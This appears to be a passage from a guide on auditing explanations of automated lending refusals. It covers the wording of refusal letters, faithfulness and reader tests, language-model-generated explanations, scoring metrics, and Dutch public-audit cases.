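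The available evidence suggests that vague reasons are a problem but doesn't show how common they are. In its withdrawn 2023 guidance, the CFPB warned that some creditors may "inappropriately rely on a checklist of reasons" from its sample forms, as reported in Auto Remarketing's *CFPB gives guidance when using AI & other tools for credit underwriting*. Loan officers can also be vague when they write reasons in their own words. Moyer, who trains bank staff, reports in *Specific Reasons When Taking Adverse Action* (2024) that non-specific reasons, such as "poor credit", appear most often when staff fill in the "other" line on the form.

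A reason can also be lawful but unhelpful, because a notice doesn't have to show how a factor counted against the applicant. Applicants can tell what was wrong from "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" but not from "Length of employment", and both are on the official list. An auditor should therefore record legal compliance and usefulness separately.

An auditor can measure how vague a single lender's stated reasons are by counting how often each phrase appears in its refusal letters. If most refused applicants receive the same two phrases although the model refused them for many different reasons, the reason codes are too broad. Letters with a handwritten or typed "other" reason need a separate sample.

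### Three letters about one refusal

The last step is the wording. Here is a technically complete letter to the declined applicant:

> The application was declined because it scored 9.5, above the maximum of 6.0 for approval. The applicant was using 82% of their available revolving credit (above the 75% threshold) and had a credit file only 14 months old (below the 24-month threshold), which together added 4.0 points. One delinquency added 3.0 points (the threshold is one), and six credit inquiries added 2.5 (the threshold is five).

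A short and faithful letter could read:

> We have declined your application because of these entries in your credit record: you use 82% of your card limits and your credit history is 14 months long, you missed a payment, and lenders checked your record 6 times recently. Your card use and the length of your history counted against you only because they occurred together. You would have got the loan with card use of 75% or lower, or with a history of at least 24 months, or with both no missed payment and no more than 4 recent checks. If any of these entries is wrong, please tell us.

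A friendly but misleading one might be:

> Thank you for applying! We can't offer you a loan yet because of a missed payment and some recent credit applications. After six months of paying your bills on time and avoiding new applications, you'll be ready to try again.

| Test | Complete | Short | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stated reason added points | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Names every feature whose change alone would have reversed the refusal | Pass | Pass | Fail |
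| Share of the 9.5 points covered | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Gives the recorded figures, so that she can check them | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Following the letter would lead to approval | Gives no advice | Pass | Fail |
| Most applicants could use it | Probably fail | Probably pass | Probably fail |

Both reasons in the friendly letter are true, but its advice won't work. After six months, her history would be 20 months long, which still counts as short. Even if the inquiries no longer counted, she would score 7, above the limit of 6, and the lender would refuse her again. The short letter leaves out the points and the limit, but she doesn't need them to find an error or decide what to change.

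To test the wording, the auditor can ask someone who hasn't seen the model's output to read the letter and write down each feature, its direction and its recorded value. The auditor then compares this list with the decision record. *How good is my story?* (2024) automated a similar check. A language model read the features, their order and their direction from written explanations, and software compared them with the SHAP values. In one test, the check flagged 8 of 60 explanations. Seven contained mistakes or ambiguous wording, and the eighth was a false alarm.

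### How far a letter may simplify

One view is that a letter may leave things out as long as nothing material is false or missing. US guidance is close to this view, since it requires lenders to give accurate principal reasons but not to explain how each one counted. A workable test of whether a fact is material is whether knowing it would change what the reader does. By this test, the lender can leave out that the missed payment was worth 3 points, but must say that the applicant's credit utilisation was high and that it counted only in combination with her short credit history.

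Others think that simple explanations of complex models are bound to mislead. Rudin makes a similar objection to explaining black boxes, and some of the lending evidence supports it. Blattner and colleagues point out that when a model has hundreds of features, each has only a small effect, so four reasons are likely to leave out more than they would for a simpler model. They also warn that a short list of drivers may lose information about unusual cases. But they don't regard this as an argument against complex models, because even a simple model leaves out many of the ways someone could come to qualify for credit. That is a good reply about advice on how to qualify, but a weaker one about the reasons for a decision, because a letter can fully explain a four-feature model even if the model uses little information about the applicant's life.

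The remaining option is to simplify the model instead of the explanation. In the FinRegLab study, one company built a model with only 20 features to make it easier to interpret. The results don't show which model was whose, but the lowest AUC was 0.844 and the highest was 0.871, so the 20-feature model was at most 0.027 below the best. That difference could still mean many more defaults for a large lender, and 20 features can interact in complicated ways, but a letter explaining a decision would omit far less.

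An auditor only has to settle this dispute for the lender being audited. If the lender's letters usually cover most of the risk-raising attributions and name every feature that could have reversed the decision on its own, the simplification does little harm. If four reasons typically cover only a third of those attributions, better wording won't help, and the lender needs to send longer explanations or show why it can't use a simpler model.

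### Layered explanations

A layered explanation starts with a short account and offers more detail to those who want it. Sections of the guidance by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute follow this format, with a summary headed "At a glance" and then a longer part headed "In more detail". The lender could send the short letter first, provide the points table and the applicant's full data on request, and keep the technical record for auditors and courts.

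This compromise fails if the first layer is misleading. An applicant who receives the friendly letter has no reason to request the points table, since she believes she already knows what to do. A lender could also disclose an awkward reason only in the second layer and claim it hid nothing. The first layer must therefore pass every test by itself, including the legal requirement to name the principal reasons.

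The auditor should also check that the layers agree. They can contradict each other if different software produces them, or if the lender generates the detailed layer months later with a newer model. Records of how many people open the detailed layer are also useful, because the lender can't rely on it to correct misunderstandings if hardly anyone reads it.

### When a language model writes the letter

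Some lenders may want a language model to turn attributions into prose. The model doesn't decide the case or choose the reasons, so its text should be easy to check against the figures it received. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* tested such a system with a small, 2.7-billion-parameter model. The prompt contained the four main drivers, their directions, and an instruction to describe how they changed the risk.

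The study examined the case of a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% chance of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. The language model's explanation left this out and instead listed the applicant's age, income and business plans as the reasons, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered the predicted risk. The study suggests that the language model's general assumptions about borrowers overrode the figures in the prompt. This is one case with a small model, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen or whether a stronger model would make them.

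The study proposes checking automatically that an explanation names only features from the supplied drivers, gives each one's direction correctly, and includes the largest driver. If an explanation fails, the lender should send a fixed template instead. These checks would have caught the bad explanation, but the lender's two-reason letter would pass all three because both reasons are among the drivers, both raised the risk, and the missed payment has the largest attribution. The auditor should therefore also apply the coverage test to the model's full output, not just to the drivers in the prompt.

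The auditor should also check numbers and causes. In the short letter, they should be able to trace 82% and 14 months to the credit record, and 75% and 24 months to the model's rules. "You are struggling with debt" would be an invented cause, because the model contains no such fact. Pan and colleagues prevented this by allowing only interpretations from a list derived from their statistical model, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". A lender could make a similar list for its letters.

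### A four-layer audit of generated explanations

The same study, published in August 2026, is also a good test of how much these checks prove. Pan and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate how much advanced maths courses would raise a student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. It also had to recommend whether to take the courses and explain why. It learned from the estimates of a statistical model, which the researchers had broken down into contributions from features such as earlier maths results. They then audited the explanations in four layers:

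| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Grounding | The contributions add up to the estimate, and every number in the text comes from the breakdown |
| Attribution | The features named are the influential ones |
| Decision | The recommendation is correct |
| Safety | The model doesn't recommend the courses to students they would harm |

The breakdown includes a residual, the part of the estimate that the named contributions don't explain. For one student, the average benefit of 0.2289, five named contributions and a residual of 0.0201 add up to the estimate of 0.2150. A lender could similarly add a sentence such as "Other entries in your record also counted against you", so that the applicant would at least know that the two reasons in her letter were not the only ones.

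On 1,834 real students, 98.8% of the language model's explanations passed the grounding check, and 81% named the same most important feature as the statistical model. The language model's recommendations agreed with the statistical model's 98.1% of the time. That figure is misleading, because the language model recommended the courses to everyone, including all 34 students for whom the statistical model had advised against them.

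Real data can't show which features matter, so Pan and colleagues also simulated data in which 3 of 21 features changed the benefit. When the language model learned from the true benefits, its explanations never named an irrelevant feature. When it learned from a realistic statistical model's estimates, 99.8% of its explanations still passed the grounding check, but on average about 26% of the features they named were irrelevant. That share varied widely between the five runs. Most of the error came from the statistical model, since 25% of the features named in its own explanations were irrelevant. In the simulation where nearly everyone benefited, the language model also recommended treatment for every person whom the treatment would harm.

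A grounding check therefore shows only that the text matches the figures it is based on. If a lender's attributions come from a method that does no better than chance on its credit model, a language model can report them accurately and the letter will still be wrong. The auditor has to test the attributions against the credit model before checking the prose. The auditor then has to report the results for unusual cases separately, because the average can be 98% even if every unusual case fails.

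## Testing explanations on the people who receive them

The short letter to the declined applicant gives the right reasons and figures, but its wording alone can't show whether she could use it. The auditor has to give it to people like her and see what they do. A UK lender may already have some evidence from such tests, because the Consumer Duty, a set of Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules, requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for customers. The auditor should ask for those results first.

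### Designing a reader test

The readers should resemble the people the lender refuses, in age, education, first language and experience of borrowing. The lender's own staff are poor substitutes because they already know what "utilisation" means. Online panels are cheap, but they leave out people who rarely use a computer, so the auditor should also test some readers by phone or in person.

Readers should see the notice exactly as the lender sends it, including the layout and the small print. They also need a fact sheet about the fictional applicant, because a real applicant would know her own finances or could look them up. The auditor then sets tasks with right answers, such as predicting the decision if one fact were different, finding an error planted in the data, or naming a useful next step. After these tasks, the auditor asks readers how satisfied they are with the explanation.

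The auditor randomly assigns each reader either the letter being tested or a different notice about the same refusal. Without this comparison group, the auditor can't tell what readers learned from the letter, because most people would guess that a missed payment counts against an applicant even if the letter didn't mention it.

Some cases must contain no error, or a reader who disputes everything would get a perfect score. Guessing can also inflate the results. If 60% of readers know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the rest guess, about 80% will get it right. Asking readers for a reason reduces this problem.

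### A sample test for the loan letter

Suppose the lender now sends the short letter, and the auditor recruits 200 people who recently applied for a loan. Half get the short letter and half get the old one, which gives only the missed payment and the inquiries as reasons. Everyone reads two cases in random order. In the accurate case, the fact sheet matches the lender's record. In the other, the fact sheet shows the applicant using 60% of her card limits, but the lender's record lists 82%.

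| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Would you dispute anything about this refusal? (both cases) | Only the card use, and only in the case with the error |
| 2. In the accurate case, what if she had not missed a payment? | Still refused |
| 3. In the accurate case, what if she used 70% of her card limits? | Approved |
| 4. What could she do this month to improve her chances? | Repay enough card debt to get down to 75% |
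| 5. Another applicant also uses 82% of his card limits. Will he be refused? | Cannot tell from this letter |
| 6. How confident are you that you could spot a mistake in such a letter? | None, but compare with question 1 |

A reasonable pass mark would require at least 80 of the 100 readers of the short letter to find the error, at least 80 to answer each of questions 2 to 4 correctly, and no more than 10 to dispute the accurate case. No law sets these numbers, so the auditor should choose them before the test and explain them in the report. If 80 of 100 readers succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate among all such readers runs from about 71% to 87%.

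The short letter should also do clearly better than the old one on questions 1 and 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, the auditor needs about 93 readers per letter. Detecting smaller differences takes far more readers. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), its researchers needed 2,215 people per group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between four kinds of notice.

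### Reading too much into an explanation

Question 5 has no pass mark because people do badly on such questions even when they understand the explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed 316 people explanations of a model's decisions on credit-limit increases. Some questions could be answered from the explanation, and for the others the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only a chart of feature attributions answered 68% of the first kind correctly, but only 29% of the second. For instance, many wrongly thought the chart showed whether raising a feature would raise the score.

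Other participants had first practised with a chatbot. The figure was 50%, compared with 29%, when the chatbot pointed out what the chart could not show, and 66% when it also gave a second explanation that answered the person's question. A lender could apply this by adding the missing fact to the letter instead of warning that the letter is incomplete.

The explanations people understand best may also mislead them most. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of explaining simple models in an experiment with 200 people. Participants understood feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary best, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. Those who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident. Psychologists call a related effect the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand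 something far better than they do.

Counterfactuals have the same problem. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that people may take a loan counterfactual to mean that similar applicants should make similar changes, which can be false for a complex model. It can be false even for the lender's points table. If the declined applicant told a friend with a long credit history to lower his card use, and the friend did so, the friend's score would stay the same.

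### Finding mistakes in a credit decision

The largest test on credit notices is the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). In it, 8,860 UK adults each judged five decisions on credit card applications, imagining they were the applicant. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. The algorithm had used false data in one refusal, relied too heavily on one fact in another, and ignored a relevant fact, such as an income of £280,000, in the third.

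Participants saw one of four notices. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

| Notice | Caught false data | Caught over-reliance on one fact | Caught ignored fact | Felt confident to challenge |
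|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Features considered | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combination | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combination and rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but were worse at catching faulty logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. About 94% of people in every group accepted the correct refusal, so those who saw all the data were not simply more suspicious. That refusal was easy to judge, though, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of the available credit.

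Whether the two kinds of logic error count as errors is also partly a matter of opinion. The researchers called a refusal wrong if their own simplified model predicted that the person would keep up with payments, but a sensible reader might still refuse someone with a recent debt collection account. Participants could directly check only the false data, and the differences between notices were small for that error.

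This matters for the short letter because the letter contains most of the lender's rule. It may help the applicant check her record but discourage her from questioning the rule. The auditor can test this by adding a third case, where the fact sheet shows she has large savings that the model doesn't use, and asking whether the lender missed anything important.

An earlier paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), also found that seeing a model's internals can make its mistakes harder to notice. In its experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone.

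People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Following its advice more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

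The likely cause was too much information. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected the mistake better than before. In the fourth, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost removed the difference between the groups. A lender could similarly ask applicants to write down their own card balances and limits before they read its figures. The auditor can test whether this helps more readers find the planted error.

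### Do explanations improve decisions?

A loan officer, by contrast, reads an explanation to decide whether to follow the model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied this kind of decision on three datasets, using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People using the system did better than either people or the system alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

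*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, found a similar pattern. It measured effects in standard deviations, the typical spread between people's results. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with AI advice alone. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a random person given advice with explanations would beat one given advice alone about 53% of the time. Studies with a high risk of bias reported larger benefits. When those studies were excluded, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

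Haag also compared how types of explanation affected the accuracy of classification decisions. Relative to AI advice alone, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between types could be due to chance. So an auditor shouldn't pass or fail a notice because of the type of explanation it uses. The analysis measured only accuracy, so it provides little evidence about whether a refused applicant can find an error or a next step.

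The way an explanation presents its figures may matter more. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, divided 236 people into four groups that estimated house prices with AI advice. One group got no explanation, and the others got feature importance scores, counterfactuals with exact values, or counterfactuals with ranges. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation. However, the difference between ranges and exact values was not significant, and none of the explanations made people better at predicting the AI's output. This is modest support for writing "75% or lower" in the loan letter instead of "75%".

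The same explanation can also affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who had screened loan or job applications. When the AI was right, explanations of the individual case led to more correct decisions than general descriptions of the model. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of the individual case made people who dislike effortful thinking less likely to copy the mistake, but made people who enjoy it more likely to copy it. That last result rests on only 133 decisions, so it needs repeating.

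People with technical training also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), researchers watched 11 data scientists use two tools, one for generalised additive models and one for SHAP, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists often misused the tools and trusted them too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several studies have found similar problems among specialists and ordinary users. So approval from a lender's analysts doesn't show that a chart is clear.

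To test loan officers, the auditor should separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each loan application before they received any AI advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals information in stages, so that researchers can measure what the explanation adds to the prediction. The auditor could have officers decide alone, then with the model's score, and then with the reasons for the score. Some of the scores must be wrong, because otherwise an officer who always agrees with the model would appear to understand the explanations perfectly.

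### Why satisfaction scores mislead

Satisfaction surveys are cheaper than these tests, and people usually rate explanations highly in them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared charts, rules and plain language, and all three raised overall trust scores. Neither result shows that the explanations enabled readers to do anything they couldn't do before.

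People can even give higher scores to explanations that help them less. In the FCA's trial, 78% of people who saw all the data and the decision rule thought they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw only the data, but the group that saw the rule made more mistakes. The chatbot that pointed out the limits of an attribution chart improved people's answers but made them rate the chart as less detailed. In a loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants reported understanding counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. Yet in Cau and Spano's summary, counterfactuals improved accuracy when the AI was right, while feature-based explanations did not significantly help.

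Raising applicants' trust is a poor goal for a refusal letter. An applicant who learns that the lender recorded her card use wrongly should trust the decision less, so a letter that hides the mistake may score higher on trust. Xuan and colleagues note that people can place high trust in unfaithful explanations regardless of how well they understand them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well a system was working.

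Trust also depends on much more than explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). An auditor can still use satisfaction scores to find letters that people consider rude or confusing, but not as evidence of comprehension.

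### Numeracy, language and accessibility

Many people have trouble with the numbers in financial documents. In a separate experiment on the cost of credit, the FCA found that participants did not understand the annual percentage rate well. This rate is the yearly cost of borrowing as a percentage. Many assumed that a lower rate always meant a lower total cost, ignoring the length of the loan.

The loan letter could cause similar mistakes. The applicant has to work out from "75% or lower" that she must repay €700. A reader might also think that "a history of at least 24 months" means the applicant must wait another 24 months, when she needs only ten more. The auditor can ask readers how much she must repay and how long she must wait. If many get these wrong, the lender should put the amounts and the waiting time in the letter.

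The auditor should test each translation separately. The short letter distinguishes changes that each work alone from changes that work only together, and a translator could easily blur that distinction. People who use screen readers, software that reads text aloud, may get nothing from a letter sent as a scanned image, or may hear table cells in a confusing order. A few sessions can reveal such faults. If a barrier stops half of screen-reader users, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five such testers will encounter it.

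Auditors also need to report results by group. Suppose 160 native speakers and 40 other readers take the test, and 90% of the native speakers find the error but only 40% of the others do. The overall rate is 80%, which meets the pass mark even though most people in the smaller group missed the error.

### Readers with nothing at stake

The main objection to these tests is that the participants haven't been refused a loan themselves. A real applicant might study the letter for an hour and ask a relative for help, or might see the word "declined" and throw the letter away. Researchers usually try to give participants a stake by paying them, but the sums are small. In the loan experiment that Cau and Spano reanalysed, people earned £0.12 for each correct answer, or £0.96 for eight.

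Random assignment should leave both groups about equally bored, so boredom shouldn't explain why one letter does better than the other. It can still change the size of the difference, since a letter that takes effort to use might work better for someone who badly needs the money than for a bored participant. The auditor should therefore put more weight on the comparison between letters than on the exact percentages. Recruiting people who have recently been refused credit also helps, because they know what it is like to receive such a letter.

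The lender could also test its letters on real applicants by randomly sending each person one of two lawful and accurate versions, then comparing how many people in each group report errors, ask for a review or later qualify. It must not plant errors in real letters, but the auditor can look for errors that have already happened. If a comparison with the credit agency's files shows that 40 past refusals used wrong data, the auditor can check how many of those 40 people complained before anyone told them about the mistake. A low number might mean that the letters were unclear, or that people noticed the mistake but had already borrowed elsewhere, so the auditor should interview some of them.

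## Weighing the results and writing the audit finding

After testing, an auditor may have dozens of conflicting results. The lender's two-reason letter is easy to read and names only features that added points, but it leaves out the two features that could each have reversed the refusal. To decide whether the lender passes, the auditor must consider how each failure affects the person who gets the letter.

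### Grading failures by their consequences

| Failure | Likely consequence for the applicant | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The letter blames her income, which the model doesn't use | She earns more, applies again and still scores 9.5 | Critical |
| The letter omits card utilisation, which alone would have reversed the refusal | She doesn't check that entry, even if it is wrong | Critical |
| The letter gives the true reasons in code | She can't use it, though an adviser might decipher it | Serious |
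| LIME gives utilisation 3.6 in one run and 3.4 in the next, but the letter stays the same | None | Minor |

The coded letter gets a lower grade than the income letter because its harm is easier to undo. The information is correct, so the lender only has to rewrite the letter. If a second run of LIME would have put different reasons in the applicant's letter, the grade for instability should rise to serious or critical.

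The auditor should report how common a failure is separately from its grade. A false reason in one letter out of a thousand is critical for the person who receives that letter, but the auditor can conclude much less about the lender from it than from a false reason in every letter.

Faithfulness and comprehensibility each need a minimum standard, because good results elsewhere can't make up for a reason that is false or that the applicant can't understand. Consistency and clarity don't make a false reason true. The lender can trade one quality for the other only if the explanation meets both minimums, for example by leaving the points out of the letter to make it easier to read. The lender must also be able to reproduce the decision, however good its other results are.

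The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and policies, used a similar rule in *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), its review of nine government algorithms. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important element.

The report should record a criterion that the auditor couldn't test as untested, not as a pass or a failure. If a supplier won't give the auditor access to its fraud check, for example, the report should state that the auditor could reach no conclusion about refusals based on that check.

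### Combining results into one score

A single score is tempting because managers can compare it across systems. In August 2026, Ralinirina and colleagues proposed a Trust Score that averages the stability of an explanation with its fidelity. To measure stability, they add a little random noise to a case ten times and compare how the explanation divides importance among the features. The result, R, is 1 if the division never changes. To measure fidelity, they replace the k highest-ranked features with their averages and calculate

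F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

where f is the model's output for case x. They average F over several values of k, from 3 to 82 of the 83 features in their malnutrition data. The Trust Score is then 0.5R + 0.5F, averaged over 30 cases.

The scores ranged from 0.640 to 0.871. SHAP on an XGBoost model scored 0.799, even though some of its explanations gave every feature zero importance. The software added a tiny number to each zero to make the calculation possible, which turned a blank explanation into 83 equal shares that look perfectly stable as long as the explanation stays blank. The model's fidelity was also about 0.620 no matter how many features the researchers removed, so the test couldn't distinguish a good ranking of features from a bad one. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge this and advise checking first whether the model has merely memorised its training data.

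The fidelity formula has a more basic problem. According to the paper's text, a value near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably changes the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when removing them changes nothing. The published figures follow the formula. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by less than 2% on average, compared with 16% for SHAP's, yet LIME got the higher Trust Score (0.812 against 0.729). Replacing F with 1 − F reverses the order, giving about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP.

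Under the published formula, the letter about the applicant's income would get a perfect score. It gives the same reason every time, so its stability (R) is 1, and removing income changes nothing, so its fidelity (F) is also 1. With the formula corrected, its fidelity falls to 0, but its Trust Score only falls to 0.5. A letter naming utilisation and the missed payment would have a corrected fidelity of 7/9.5, or 0.74. If its stability were only 0.2, it would score 0.47, less than the letter with the invented reason. No correction to the formula can prevent this, because the Trust Score is an average, so stability can make up for a false explanation.

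Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest that stability may deserve more weight when the readers are not technical. This would be a mistake for refusal letters, because non-technical readers are the least able to notice a false reason.

A summary score can still help a developer choose between explanation tools that have met every minimum standard. An auditor who receives such a score from a lender should ask for its components and for the cases with the worst results.

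### A finding for the declined loan

A good finding contains enough detail for someone who disagrees with it to repeat the work. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, describe audit reports that contain findings in a standard format along with the auditor's opinion. Here is a finding about the lender's two-reason letters, with invented sample results:

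| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A refused applicant can tell from the lender's explanation which of her data counted against her (GDPR Article 15(1)(h)). |
| Evidence | 177 refusals, with 59 drawn at random from each possible score (6.5, 7 and 9.5); their letters and decision records; the frozen model and letter software. The lender gives the same two reasons to people who ask for a fuller explanation. |
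| Test | The auditor replayed each decision, changed each feature in turn, and compared the features that had added points with those in the letter. |
| Result | Not met; critical. Every letter omitted at least one feature that would have reversed the refusal if changed alone. At 9.5, every letter omitted both such features, card utilisation and length of history. |
| Cause | The software splits the 4 joint points equally between utilisation and history, then prints only the two largest reasons. The lender never tested it on features that act together. |
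| Consequence | Applicants may miss errors in their records and work on the wrong problem before they reapply. |
| Remedy | Give high utilisation and short history as a joint reason, list every feature that added points, and send corrected letters to people already refused. The auditor then tests a new sample. |
| Remaining uncertainty | The result covers only the frozen version. An employee confirms each refusal, so the lender may dispute that the GDPR right applies. Nobody knows how many applicants overlooked an error because of these letters. |

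The cause determines the remedy. If the auditor had written only that "the letters were incomplete", the lender might have corrected those 177 letters without changing the software.

In the opinion, the auditor then weighs this finding with the others. For this lender, the opinion could read, "The lender can explain its decisions to an auditor, but it does not adequately explain them to the people it refuses." With this wording, the auditor credits the lender for a readable model and good records without letting them offset the inadequate refusal letters.

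### Choosing a remedy

Rewording the notice is the cheapest remedy, and it is enough when the letter contains the right reasons but readers misunderstand them. The lender could fix the coded letter this way, but not the two-reason letter, because the software discards utilisation and history before anyone writes the letter.

For that letter, the lender has to change its explanation method but can keep its model. It can change how it groups features, which reference it uses or how many reasons it prints. A lender with a complex model might have to replace its explanation tool. The auditor then has to repeat both the faithfulness tests and the reader tests, since more accurate reasons can be harder to understand.

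Replacing the model makes sense if no available method explains it faithfully, or if a faithful explanation would be too long for anyone to use. The lender in the example has no reason to do this, because its points table is already readable.

The last resort is to stop automating the decision, which is justified if the lender can't establish how it reaches its decisions or if false letters would keep going out during a long repair. But stopping has drawbacks too. The Court of Audit describes a risk model that the Dutch benefits office switched off in 2020 because it didn't comply with data protection rules. The model had picked out the applications most likely to contain errors, and without it the office needed more people to check applications.

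A lender can also stop only part of the automation. A Dutch business support scheme in the same review approved low-risk applications automatically but never rejected anyone without involving a civil servant. The lender could keep its automatic approvals and have loan officers decide the rest. The auditor would still have to check the officers' reasons, because people can give vague or false ones too.

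### How public bodies have judged explainability

In the Court of Audit's review, three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. Explainability was seldom the main problem. The auditors could inspect most of the models and explain in outline how they worked, and applicants to the four partly automated schemes received some account of the logic, for example by letter. More often, organisations didn't know whether only the right staff could access or change the algorithm. The auditors chose high-risk algorithms, so the results don't represent the government as a whole.

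The clearest failure of explainability concerned software that checks passport photos. The responsible agency had outsourced the software without clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency could not see which features the algorithm used or check that it still worked as intended.

Being able to explain a model in outline is a much lower standard than giving each person the right reasons. The lender's points table would easily meet the lower standard, even though the lender's letters are critically flawed.

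A more recent Dutch investigation went further and compared a published model with the code in use. For *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined four tools that the probation service used to predict reoffending. One of them, OXREC, is a linear model whose formulas and weights are public. The inspectorate found that the service's software had contained errors since 2018. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and used a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 for drug problems when predicting general reoffending. The service also applied the model as if nobody had a serious mental illness.

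The inspectors simulated the model with and without these and other faults. They estimated that if the service had used the model as intended, about 21% of the risk categories for general reoffending would have been different, usually higher. Anyone who used the published formulas to explain a score would have accurately described a different model from the one the service was running.

Probation staff couldn't see the weights, so they couldn't tell which facts had contributed most to a high score. They heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Their final judgement matched OXREC's category in 78% of cases, but the inspectors couldn't establish how often staff would have reached the same judgement without OXREC.

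The labels were also easy to misread. OXREC labels the risk of general reoffending "high" at 50% or above, while STATIC-99R, a tool for assessing sex offenders, labels a risk "high" at 19.6% or above and doesn't show staff the percentage.

The inspectors concluded that the probation service was transparent about its tools but did not use OXREC responsibly. They wanted it to fix the software quickly or suspend OXREC. The service warned that suspension would seriously disrupt its work. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the service has stopped using the systems while it reviews its use of risk assessment programs.

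Public auditors have some shared guidance in a joint white paper on machine learning by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. The Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a working tool with a catalogue for auditors. Practical experience was limited, though, and the UK's National Audit Office reported in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it had not come across many machine-learning models in public decision-making.

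Finding the systems can be difficult. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations, and only 5% of them were in the public algorithm register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits.

Some regulators intervene before a system reaches the public. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how the Irish regulator supervised technology companies' AI products from 2021 to 2025. The companies took part voluntarily, and the aim was to find serious risks before launch. This can improve a product's design, but before launch there are no real decisions to replay or letters to check. Companies that took part therefore still need an audit later.

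In the United States, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) covered examinations of lenders that use credit scoring models. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB highlights fair lending risks in advanced credit scoring models* (2025) called it the agency's clearest direction yet on issues including how lenders derive the reasons in their notices from machine-learning models.

### When to repeat the audit

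A finding applies only to the version that the auditor tested. Most changes call for a partial repeat:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording or layout | Reader tests and the comparison of the letter with the model's output |
| New explanation software, reference or grouping | Faithfulness tests, then reader tests if the letters change |
| Retrained model | Replay, faithfulness tests and counterfactuals |
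| New data source or definition | Input checks, then the same tests as for a retrained model |
| New threshold or outside rule | Replay, counterfactuals and a check of which features could reverse the decision |

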